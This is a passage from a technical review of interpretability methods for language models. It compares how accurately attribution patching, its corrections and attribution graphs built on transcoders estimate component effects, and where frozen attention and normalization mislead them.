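Typical components have much smaller errors than the most important ones. In tests that measured error relative to each component's own effect, the median error for an attention head was 4% to 7% in four models. It was about 35% for the inputs to neurons and 42% to 45% for the whole residual stream at one position. For neurons after the activation function, it was only 4% to 6%, and the HVP correction barely reduced it.

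The estimates were most accurate for sparse features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small on the name task. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, even before correction. One feature is a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is a small change, and linear approximations are more accurate for small changes. The result covers one task in one small model, but it suggests that attribution patching is more reliable for single features than for heads or whole layers.

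### Flagging unreliable estimates

A researcher who could tell which estimates were unreliable would know which components to patch properly. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the Hessian term relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat I(n)|} .$$

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. At $\tilde R = 1$, the missing term is as large as the estimate. The attention example above has a score of about 4, which correctly signals a problem even though the correction is much too small. The score also tends to be high after cancellation, because the estimate in the denominator is close to zero.

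To test whether the score identifies estimates with a relative error above 50%, they computed it for 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. This implies that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flagged component was a little over twice as likely as a random one to have a bad estimate. In another experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so the right threshold seems to depend heavily on the components and prompts being studied.

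The 11% of bad estimates that go unflagged are a bigger concern than the false alarms, because the researcher has no reason to recheck them.

Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with high scores, and applying the HVP correction only to the flagged components. But computing the score already requires the Hessian term, after which the correction is just an addition. The score seems more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

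Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) best shows why the gradient error matters. It is one of the heads that detect the repeated name in the name task. Over 50 prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Someone who checked only the top 26 heads by patching them would have missed this known part of the circuit. The HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, well over the threshold.

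Across the whole task, the ranking was much better than this case suggests. Attribution patching found 19 of the true top 20 heads, and the HVP correction found all 20. The head that attribution patching missed ranked seventh, which the 95% overlap does not show.

The correction also has a problem with cost. Exactly patching one head takes one forward pass, so a correction that needs its own passes for each head saves nothing. It has to serve many components at once. Zhang and Wang describe reading the corrections for all components off a single Hessian-vector product, in which every component changes together. If $\delta_i$ is the change to component $i$ and $H_{ij}$ is the block of the Hessian that links components $i$ and $j$, the part belonging to $i$ is

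$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

Only the first term is part of the effect of patching $i$ alone. The sum contains interactions with everything else that changed, and it can be large. A later paper by Zhang and colleagues describes how to remove it on average by multiplying each component's change by a random sign and repeating. The interactions average to zero over many repetitions, but with few repetitions they leave noise, and every repetition adds computation.

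### Averaging gradients along the path

Integrated gradients, an older method from image classification, avoids second derivatives. It moves the component gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and averages the gradient along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$I(n) = \int_0^1 \nabla F_n\big(n(x_{\text{clean}}) + t\,\delta\big)^{\top}\delta \; dt ,$$

so the result is exact if the average is. In practice one takes a handful of points. As *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) notes, a five-point version that takes the gradient at the start of each step uses the same gradients as five-step HVP, just without the Hessian terms. In the attention example it predicts a fall of 0.78, against 0.92 with the Hessian terms and a true fall of 0.88.

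*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that when the entire state at one location is patched, a single gradient taken at the midpoint between the clean and corrupted states leaves only a third-order error in the size of the change. Attribution patching takes the gradient at the clean state, which leaves a second-order error. The midpoint gradient is more accurate because the two endpoints are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so the squared terms in their expansions are equal and cancel when one expansion is subtracted from the other.

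In the attention example, the midpoint is a score of 2, where the slope is 0.105, so the predicted fall is 0.84. This single gradient gives a more accurate estimate than five gradients on the same path. But if the patch moves the score from 6 to −6, the midpoint is 0, where the curve is steepest, and the predicted fall is 3.0 for a weight that can fall by at most 1. The midpoint estimate leaves out third-order terms, which are small only if the patch is small.

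The midpoint method also can't share one gradient among many components, as attribution patching does. Suppose the whole state changes by $\Delta$ but the patch replaces only a part of it, $v$. The gradient at the midpoint of the whole change then leaves a second-order error of $\tfrac12 v^{\top}H(v-\Delta)$, which is zero for the full patch $v = \Delta$ but generally not for a smaller one. Getting the improved accuracy for every component would require running the model with each component at its own midpoint, and the same compute could be used to patch each component exactly.

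Integrated gradients has the same difficulty, and researchers use it in two different forms. Zhang and Wang move one head at a time and hold the others at their clean values. This targets the true patching effect, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and one task takes about 25 GPU-days. The single-head form is useful for checking other estimates, but it doesn't save compute, since patching every head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

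The practical form is EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024. It moves everything from clean to corrupted together in a few steps and averages the edge scores over those steps, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of edges. It also measures something different, as two toy models show. Each model has two components, $u$ and $v$, which equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

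- If the metric is $uv$, the output needs both components. Patching either one alone lowers the metric by 1. On the joint path, the gradient for $u$ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so each component gets a score of −½.
- If the metric is $u + v - uv$, either component is enough. Patching one alone has no effect at all. On the joint path, the gradient for $u$ rises from 0 to 1, and each component again gets −½.

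EAP-IG gives the same scores in both cases, and they always add up to the effect of changing both components. In both models, the scores are wrong as estimates of the effect of patching a single component. In the second model, however, EAP-IG detects two components that matter together, which patching one at a time would miss.

To avoid the flat regions, EAP-GP, the method of Zhang, Dong and colleagues from the previous section, replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the gradients.

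### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Some methods use the same amount of compute as attribution patching but change how the backward pass treats the nonlinear steps. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant. For an activation function, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which amounts to the average slope between zero and the current value. In some newer models, each MLP multiplies two signals together, and RelP gives each signal half of the credit. It uses the ordinary gradient for attention.

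They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task in eight models. In GPT-2 large, the correlation between estimated and true effects for MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were also large for the residual stream, where normalization causes the largest errors. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, had the weakest results, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62 for all three kinds of component.

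Correlation is a limited measure of error because it would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true value, and because one extreme value can dominate it. The near-zero correlation for GPT-2 large may be due in large part to a few layers with very inaccurate estimates. The first MLP is likely one of them, since attribution patching is known to approximate its effect poorly in GPT-2 small.

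*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents GIM, a method that deliberately departs from the effect of patching one component. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that hold the same information. Lowering one attention score moves weight to the other position and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient with respect to that score is therefore zero, which is correct for a single patch. But lowering both scores would change the output. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair, and found between 65 and 1,200 instances per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

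GIM changes the backward pass in three ways.

1. It recomputes the softmax at twice the normal temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. Positions with different information then get more weight, and the gradient no longer vanishes.
2. It treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant, as RelP does.
3. It divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two signals. If both signals are proportional to $x$, the product grows with $x^2$, and the gradient predicts twice the true change when $x$ goes to zero.

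Edin and colleagues admit that the first change is crude. It assumes that a perturbation always affects all the interacting attention scores, which may not hold for a given input.

### Learning from a few exact patches

Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, patches a few components exactly, measures the errors in their estimates, and uses those errors to adjust the other estimates, without trying to model the error. This can work because many components have errors of the same sign on a single prompt, and the same component tends to be wrong in the same way across prompts of one task.

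For a single prompt, the procedure sorts the components in a layer by estimated effect and draws a small sample from all parts of the list. It patches these exactly and adds their median error to every unpatched estimate. It uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative; taking the median error from the largest components instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

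Adding the same amount to all the unpatched estimates helps less than it seems to in finding a missed component. It leaves their signed order unchanged, so a badly underestimated component does not move up relative to the other unpatched components. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

The version that works across prompts learns a separate average error for each component. On factual recall, where the HVP correction had helped little in other models, this version reduced the error of the average effects for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by 75% to 79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection bias, since they had collected exact measurements mainly for heads with large estimates. The method is worthwhile only for analyses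 with many prompts, with a minimum of roughly 500 to 2,700.

### Accurate components and faithful circuits

A researcher may want the scores for a different purpose, which is to choose a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is switched off. The standard comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. It keeps the top-scoring edges, gives all the others their values from the corrupted prompt, and measures the faithfulness of what remains:

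$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. MIB computes $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and summarises the curve with CPR, the average of $f$ (higher is better), and CMD, the average distance between $f$ and 1 (lower is better).

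CPR can exceed 1 because some of a model's edges work against the right answer, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. The table combines CPR scores from Edin and colleagues with those for five-step HVP from Zhang and Wang. The multiple-choice questions are about the colour of an object that the prompt has just described.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B, names |
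|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 3.20 |
| HVP, five steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 3.54 |

Exact edge patching has no approximation error because it measures each edge's effect by intervening. It has the best score on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen2.5-0.5B three approximate methods beat it on both tasks. When two edges can replace each other, an exact ranking places both near the bottom, so the benchmark removes both and the behaviour breaks. A method that estimates joint effects keeps them.

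GIM also shows that accurate estimates and good circuits don't always go together. It estimates the effect of a single patch poorly, but its circuits scored highest of these methods. On the name task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error for the five most important heads was 55%, compared with 18% for plain attribution patching, yet its circuits scored 2.24, compared with 1.20. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly less accurate than attribution patching in twelve of thirteen combinations of model and task.

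The two MIB scores can also disagree. On the name task in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found that plain edge attribution patching had the lowest CPR of the four methods they compared but the best CMD. CPR rises when a circuit exceeds the model's own logit difference, whereas CMD counts the excess as an error. GIM's average CPR of 3.54 on that task means its circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the model does. Edin and colleagues found that GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG on CMD. They object that CMD ranks edges by absolute score, so a method that correctly identifies harmful edges has to include them in its circuits, which then perform worse. But the harmful edges are part of why the model gave its answer, and a circuit without them makes the model look more confident than it is.

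## How attribution graphs make their edges linear

An edge in an attribution graph gives the share of a feature's input, on one prompt, that came directly from one earlier node. These shares are well defined only if everything between the two nodes is linear. The original model has nonlinearities there, so Ameisen and colleagues rebuild it for each prompt to make the connections between nodes linear.

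### Building the local replacement model

When a cross-layer transcoder replaces all of a model's MLPs at once, its errors compound because each layer's features read a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have distorted. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a token accuracy of 59% for such a full replacement of GPT-2 small. An attribution graph describes a more accurate substitute, the local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. Constructing this model takes five steps.

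1. Run the original model on the prompt and store every MLP output, attention weight and normalization denominator.
2. Compute the feature activations from the original residual stream, and replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the real MLP output at each layer and token, and add this error back as a constant vector.
4. Hold all attention weights at their stored values.
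5. Hold all normalization denominators at their stored values.

The reconstruction plus its error equals the real MLP output, so every activation and logit matches the original model on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because one that produced random vectors would match just as well, with very large error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the resulting model to a Taylor approximation because it can diverge from the original once anything changes.

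Step 5 freezes only the division. Some normalization steps also subtract the mean and multiply by learned weights. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that neighbouring layers can absorb these operations because they are linear. Dunefsky and colleagues had already treated normalization as multiplication by a constant in their transcoder circuits, measuring the constant from the vector's length before and after the step.

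The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. A feature's preactivation is its total input, the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues use the JumpReLU function, which outputs the preactivation if it is above a learned threshold and zero otherwise.

### The edge formula

The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

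$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is called the virtual weight. The virtual weight is the derivative of the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. A stop-gradient makes the backward pass treat a value as a constant.

For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is

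$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell\to t}\; e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ maps a vector from the source's token position and layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer in the frozen model. It sums over every route that uses only the residual stream and attention heads. Each head on a route multiplies the vector by the head's output-value matrix and the stored attention weight, while the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged.

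Suppose the source feature is on the token "Dallas" and has an activation of 2, and the target feature is on the prompt's last token. One head attends from the last token to "Dallas" with a weight of 0.6. The head's output-value matrix transforms the source's decoder vector, and the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector is 2.5. If we ignore normalization and all other routes, the virtual weight is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 and the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

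Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe how to compute all the edges into one target with a single backward pass. The software inserts the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the target's input and propagates it backward. The dot product of the resulting gradient with each earlier node's output vector is the weight of the edge from that node. The software repeats this for each target. If the target is an output logit, it inserts the vector that produces the token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over all tokens, so the edges explain the token's logit relative to the average logit.

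In the frozen model, the residual stream that a feature reads is a sum of everything that the embeddings, earlier features and error vectors wrote, after linear transformations. The feature's preactivation $h_t$ is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t} .$$

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write the sum this way in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. Ameisen and colleagues print it with $w$ in place of $A$, apparently by mistake, since the virtual weights $w$ leave out how active each source is. If the model has bias terms, the sum also needs a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues give the biases their own nodes.

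### Decomposing an activation and predicting a change

The sum gives the exact contribution of each input to the preactivation on this prompt, but it does not necessarily predict what would happen if one of the inputs changed. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) draws the same distinction for a related method, which measures contributions to the computation the model performed rather than causal effects under intervention.

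The activation threshold alone can make an edge's share of a feature's preactivation differ from the effect of removing that edge. Suppose a feature activates only when its preactivation is above 4, and its three incoming edges contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Its preactivation is 5, so it is active with a value of 5. The 1.5 edge supplies 30% of the total, but removing it lowers the preactivation to 3.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off entirely instead of weakening by 30%.

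| Input removed | Share of the total | Preactivation left | Activation | Fall in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 3.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The error carries over to everything the feature affects. If the feature adds 2 to the logit of the model's answer, removing the input of 1.5 lowers that logit by 2, not the 0.6 predicted from its share of the feature's input. Removing the input of 3 has the same effect, although its edge is twice as large. This error occurs within the local replacement model, even with a perfect transcoder and correctly frozen attention.

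Transcoders with a plain ReLU have no jump, but they can be just as sensitive. With the same three inputs and a bias of −4, the activation is 1, and removing even the 0.5 input halves it.

Ameisen and colleagues use addition to show that thresholds matter for the computation itself. Suppose a feature receives separate inputs from the first and second numbers in a sum. Its preactivations for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same four inputs. If the feature is above its threshold for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above it for 1+3 or 2+4, so no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The researchers found intermediate features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that act as lookup tables, for example one that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The edges into such a feature show a contribution from each number, but the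 threshold makes the feature activate only when both are present.

### Comparison with attribution patching

Both methods multiply a gradient by an activation or a change in one, which makes them easy to confuse.

| | Attribution patching | Edge in an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A clean and a corrupted prompt | One prompt |
| Value multiplied by the gradient | Change in the component between the prompts | The source's whole activation |
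| Gradient taken of | The final metric | The target's preactivation, or a logit |
| Effect measured | Total effect, by all routes | Direct effect, by routes with no other feature in between |
| MLPs and attention patterns | The gradient passes through them | Stop-gradients hold them constant |
| Backward passes | One for all components | One for each target |

Attribution graphs use one prompt instead of comparing two, and this affects which components look important. Patching between two addition problems misses a feature that recognises arithmetic, because it is active in both. An attribution graph implicitly compares the feature with its absence, so the same feature can have large edges. Ameisen and colleagues often omit such features from their simplified diagrams because they consider them necessary but "boring".

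Attribution patching can go wrong because it extrapolates through nonlinear layers. An edge in an attribution graph needs no such extrapolation, because the route it measures is linear in the local replacement model. The edge can still misrepresent the original model, since the local replacement model freezes or omits parts of it. Frozen attention is the largest omission and the subject of the next section.

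### Rescaling by normalization

Freezing a denominator hides any effect that one component has on another through the overall size of the residual stream. Suppose component A writes (6, 0) to a two-coordinate residual stream and component B writes (0, 8). The sum has length 10, so rescaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). If a logit reads only the second coordinate, its value is 0.8. With the denominator frozen at 10, all of that comes from B, and the edge from A is zero. But removing A leaves (0, 8), which rescales to (0, 1), and the logit rises to 1.0.

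Every surviving component's contribution grows by the ratio of the old denominator to the new one, here 10/8 = 1.25. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that earlier work attributed part of the self-repair after removing attention heads to this rescaling. Some apparent compensation may therefore involve no backup component.

Baroni and colleagues measured how much freezing the final normalization denominator matters in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they removed the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalization and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this true direct effect with the estimate that uses the stored denominator. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They then used fine-tuning to replace the model's normalization steps with fixed linear ones, and the error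 fell to zero. An attribution graph's edges to the logits use the same frozen denominator, but its nodes are mostly single features, and removing one should usually change the denominator less than removing a whole head.

The same experiment shows that the two methods err for different reasons. Nanda had blamed normalization for the poor performance of attribution patching on whole residual streams, but removing normalization did not make it more accurate. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause most of its error. The fine-tuned model isn't identical to the original, but they also compared it with a model that was fine-tuned by the same amount with its normalization intact.

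The direction of the error from freezing a denominator is hard to predict. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed four selected coordinates at the inputs to certain attention layers. Freezing the denominator instead of recomputing it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 4.5% to 15.2% in the smaller of two models, but lowered it from 28.9% to 22.3% in the larger. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing denominators also explain why perturbations of the local replacement model often have effects of the wrong size even when the direction is about right.

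Some components may work almost entirely through the denominator. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium. These neurons have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount, so they don't favour any token. Replacing their values with averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without normalization. This suggests that the neurons regulate the model's confidence by changing the denominator. In an attribution graph, a feature with this role would have an edge of about zero to every logit, so it would look the same as a feature with no role in the output.

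### Features that stayed inactive

Showing only active features keeps an attribution graph to a workable size. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token. But this leaves out inactive features, and a model's output can depend on a feature having been suppressed.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their work on hallucination. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for known people and things. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the known-entity features help keep the "can't answer" features off, and the model answers. With the threshold of 4 from before, suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 6 from its other inputs and −3 from a known-entity feature. Its preactivation is 3, so it stays inactive and has no node in the graph. The graph therefore also omits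 the −3 edge that kept it inactive. Without the known-entity feature, the "can't answer" feature would activate at 6 and might turn the answer into a refusal.

If the suppression had been weaker, say −1, the feature would have stayed active at 5 and the graph would have included the negative edge. Graphs therefore show inhibition only when the feature stays active despite it.

A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but there are millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This method needs a second prompt, which attribution graphs otherwise don't, and the researcher has to know what contrast to look for. They also suggest searching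 for features that are one ablation away from becoming active, which wouldn't require knowing the contrast in advance but would take many more runs of the model.

### Causes upstream of an error node

Error nodes have outgoing edges because the missing part of each MLP output still affects later layers. They have no incoming edges because the local replacement model adds the errors as constants, even though the missing output depended on earlier layers in the original model. If the word "Dallas" affected the answer partly through something that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, the graph shows that part of the effect as coming from an error node, with no edges connecting it back to "Dallas".

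Ameisen and colleagues report sizable errors even for their largest transcoders, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are averages, and the errors can be much larger on unusual text. In one case, a model refused a harmful request whose spelling the researchers had deliberately garbled. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They think the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training data. This limits the method's use in safety work, where strange prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

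When a transcoder fails to learn a feature, the model can also appear to lack an ability that it has. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "is" and "are" before stating how many animals remain after some have left. They found features for the number 1 more often than for higher numbers. They could not tell whether the models lack features for the higher numbers or the transcoders failed to learn them.

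### A small error does not guarantee the same mechanism

Error nodes show where a transcoder's output is wrong, but a transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. Olah (2025) built a simple case in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, and asked readers to treat its claims with low confidence. The toy model computes the absolute value of each input number separately, which takes two ReLU neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly those neurons.

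Olah then set 5% of the training data to a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and outputs the whole answer. The sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. But the original model processes $p$ the same way as any other input.

Suppose the extra feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes (1, 1, 1). On $p$, its activation is 1 and the reconstruction error is zero. The graph shows all three inputs contributing to all three outputs, although in the real model each output depends on only one input. If $x_1$ is set to zero, the real model outputs (0, 1, 1), but the extra feature switches off and the transcoder outputs (0, 0, 0) unless other features take over.

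As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. Comparing how the two respond to small random changes in the input makes this computationally practical. In the toy case, this training removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah doubts that matching the derivatives exactly is desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds many small derivatives that don't correspond to meaningful computation.

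Goodfire's replication may show a similar problem in a real model. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the transcoder feature with the largest edge to "18" also promoted later years. But when Goodfire varied the starting year, the years the feature promoted hardly changed, and it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire suggests the discrepancy may come from looking at one feature in isolation, since several features together might still compare the years correctly.

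### Chains that cross-layer features collapse

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. Average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3.

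Merging is reasonable when successive layers only repeat the same information. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalization shrinks the relative size of anything written early, so the model has to keep amplifying it. Showing the amplification as one feature makes the graph easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain.

But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this chain. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph has the right start and end but the wrong mechanism.

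*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network with weights set by hand to compute "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true". The first layer checks each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs straight to the final answer. Removing the second-layer neuron breaks the real network, but one could not predict this from the transcoder's circuit. A per-layer transcoder did learn the second step.

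The training penalty for each active feature increases with the length of its decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1 has a concatenated length of 3, not 9. Once an early feature is active, using it to write a later result directly can therefore add much less to the penalty than activating a second feature.

Whether this happens in language models is less certain. In Gemma-2 2B, with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the top logit came from features in the first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread evenly over the layers. The researchers also compared graphs for the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing two of these changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar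 effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorisation. The intervention is good evidence that the verb features matter, but the researchers acknowledge that without a known circuit they can't be sure which graph is more accurate.

One reader of the original post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it gives wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. The researchers agreed the test would be useful, but replied that two procedures can give the same output on every input and still work differently inside. Another reader described the licence example as a single feature that the transcoder happened to miss. The researchers had proposed penalising the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that features writing to many layers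 would no longer get a reduced penalty. A third reader had already tried this on Qwen 3 and found little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

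## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed

An attribution graph treats every attention weight as a constant. It therefore shows what a head copied, but not why the head attended to the position it copied from. If the inputs to a head change slightly, the product rule splits the change in its output into two parts:

$$\delta h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \delta x_j \;+\; \sum_j \delta A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

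The first sum is the change in the copied content, and the second is the change in where the head attends. Freezing attention sets $\delta A_{ij}$ to zero, which removes the second sum.

Suppose a head attends to the token "Sally" with a weight of 0.9, and each unit of attention adds 5 to the logit of "Sally". The graph shows an edge of 4.5 from the "Sally" feature to the logit. Suppose also that a second feature on the same token makes the head attend there, and that the weight would be 0.1 without it. Removing this second feature would lower the logit by 4, but its edge to the logit is zero if it contributes nothing to the copied content.

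Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which their 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by affecting attention patterns.

Researchers froze attention to keep the edges linear and well defined. This also follows the established practice of first explaining the model's behaviour given its attention patterns, then explaining the patterns separately. In 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* still freezes attention in language models, and *DifFRACT* does so in an image generator, leaving the causes of attention to future work.

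### Two prompts the original graphs could not explain

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. It shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model picked that word over the other earlier words.

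The model probably predicts "Sally" using induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backward.

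The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, the main cause of this answer is a feature that activates on tokens following "(B)", with other paths from the "B" token itself and through a "say B" feature. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three "correct answer" features that activate on the right option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer.

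Ameisen and colleagues say that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They say they focused on case studies where attention was not the crux of the computation, so the prompts in their published successes are not a representative sample.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation with a method they call QK attribution. It explains the attention score, the number a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it attends to, the score is

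$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K .$$

This function is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector when the other is fixed. A sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of active features plus a remainder $r$, which contains the bias and the reconstruction error. With activations $a_i$ on the query side and $b_j$ on the key side, and feature vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, multiplying out gives

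$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{(terms containing } r_q \text{ or } r_k).$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features and disappears if either is inactive, so there is no natural way to divide it between the two. The terms add up exactly to the score, but with 100 active features at each position, one score in one head has 10,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and read the largest.

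If a normalization step comes before the head, the method has to linearize it first. Many models rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position, so part of the attention score comes from information that is not in the residual stream.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

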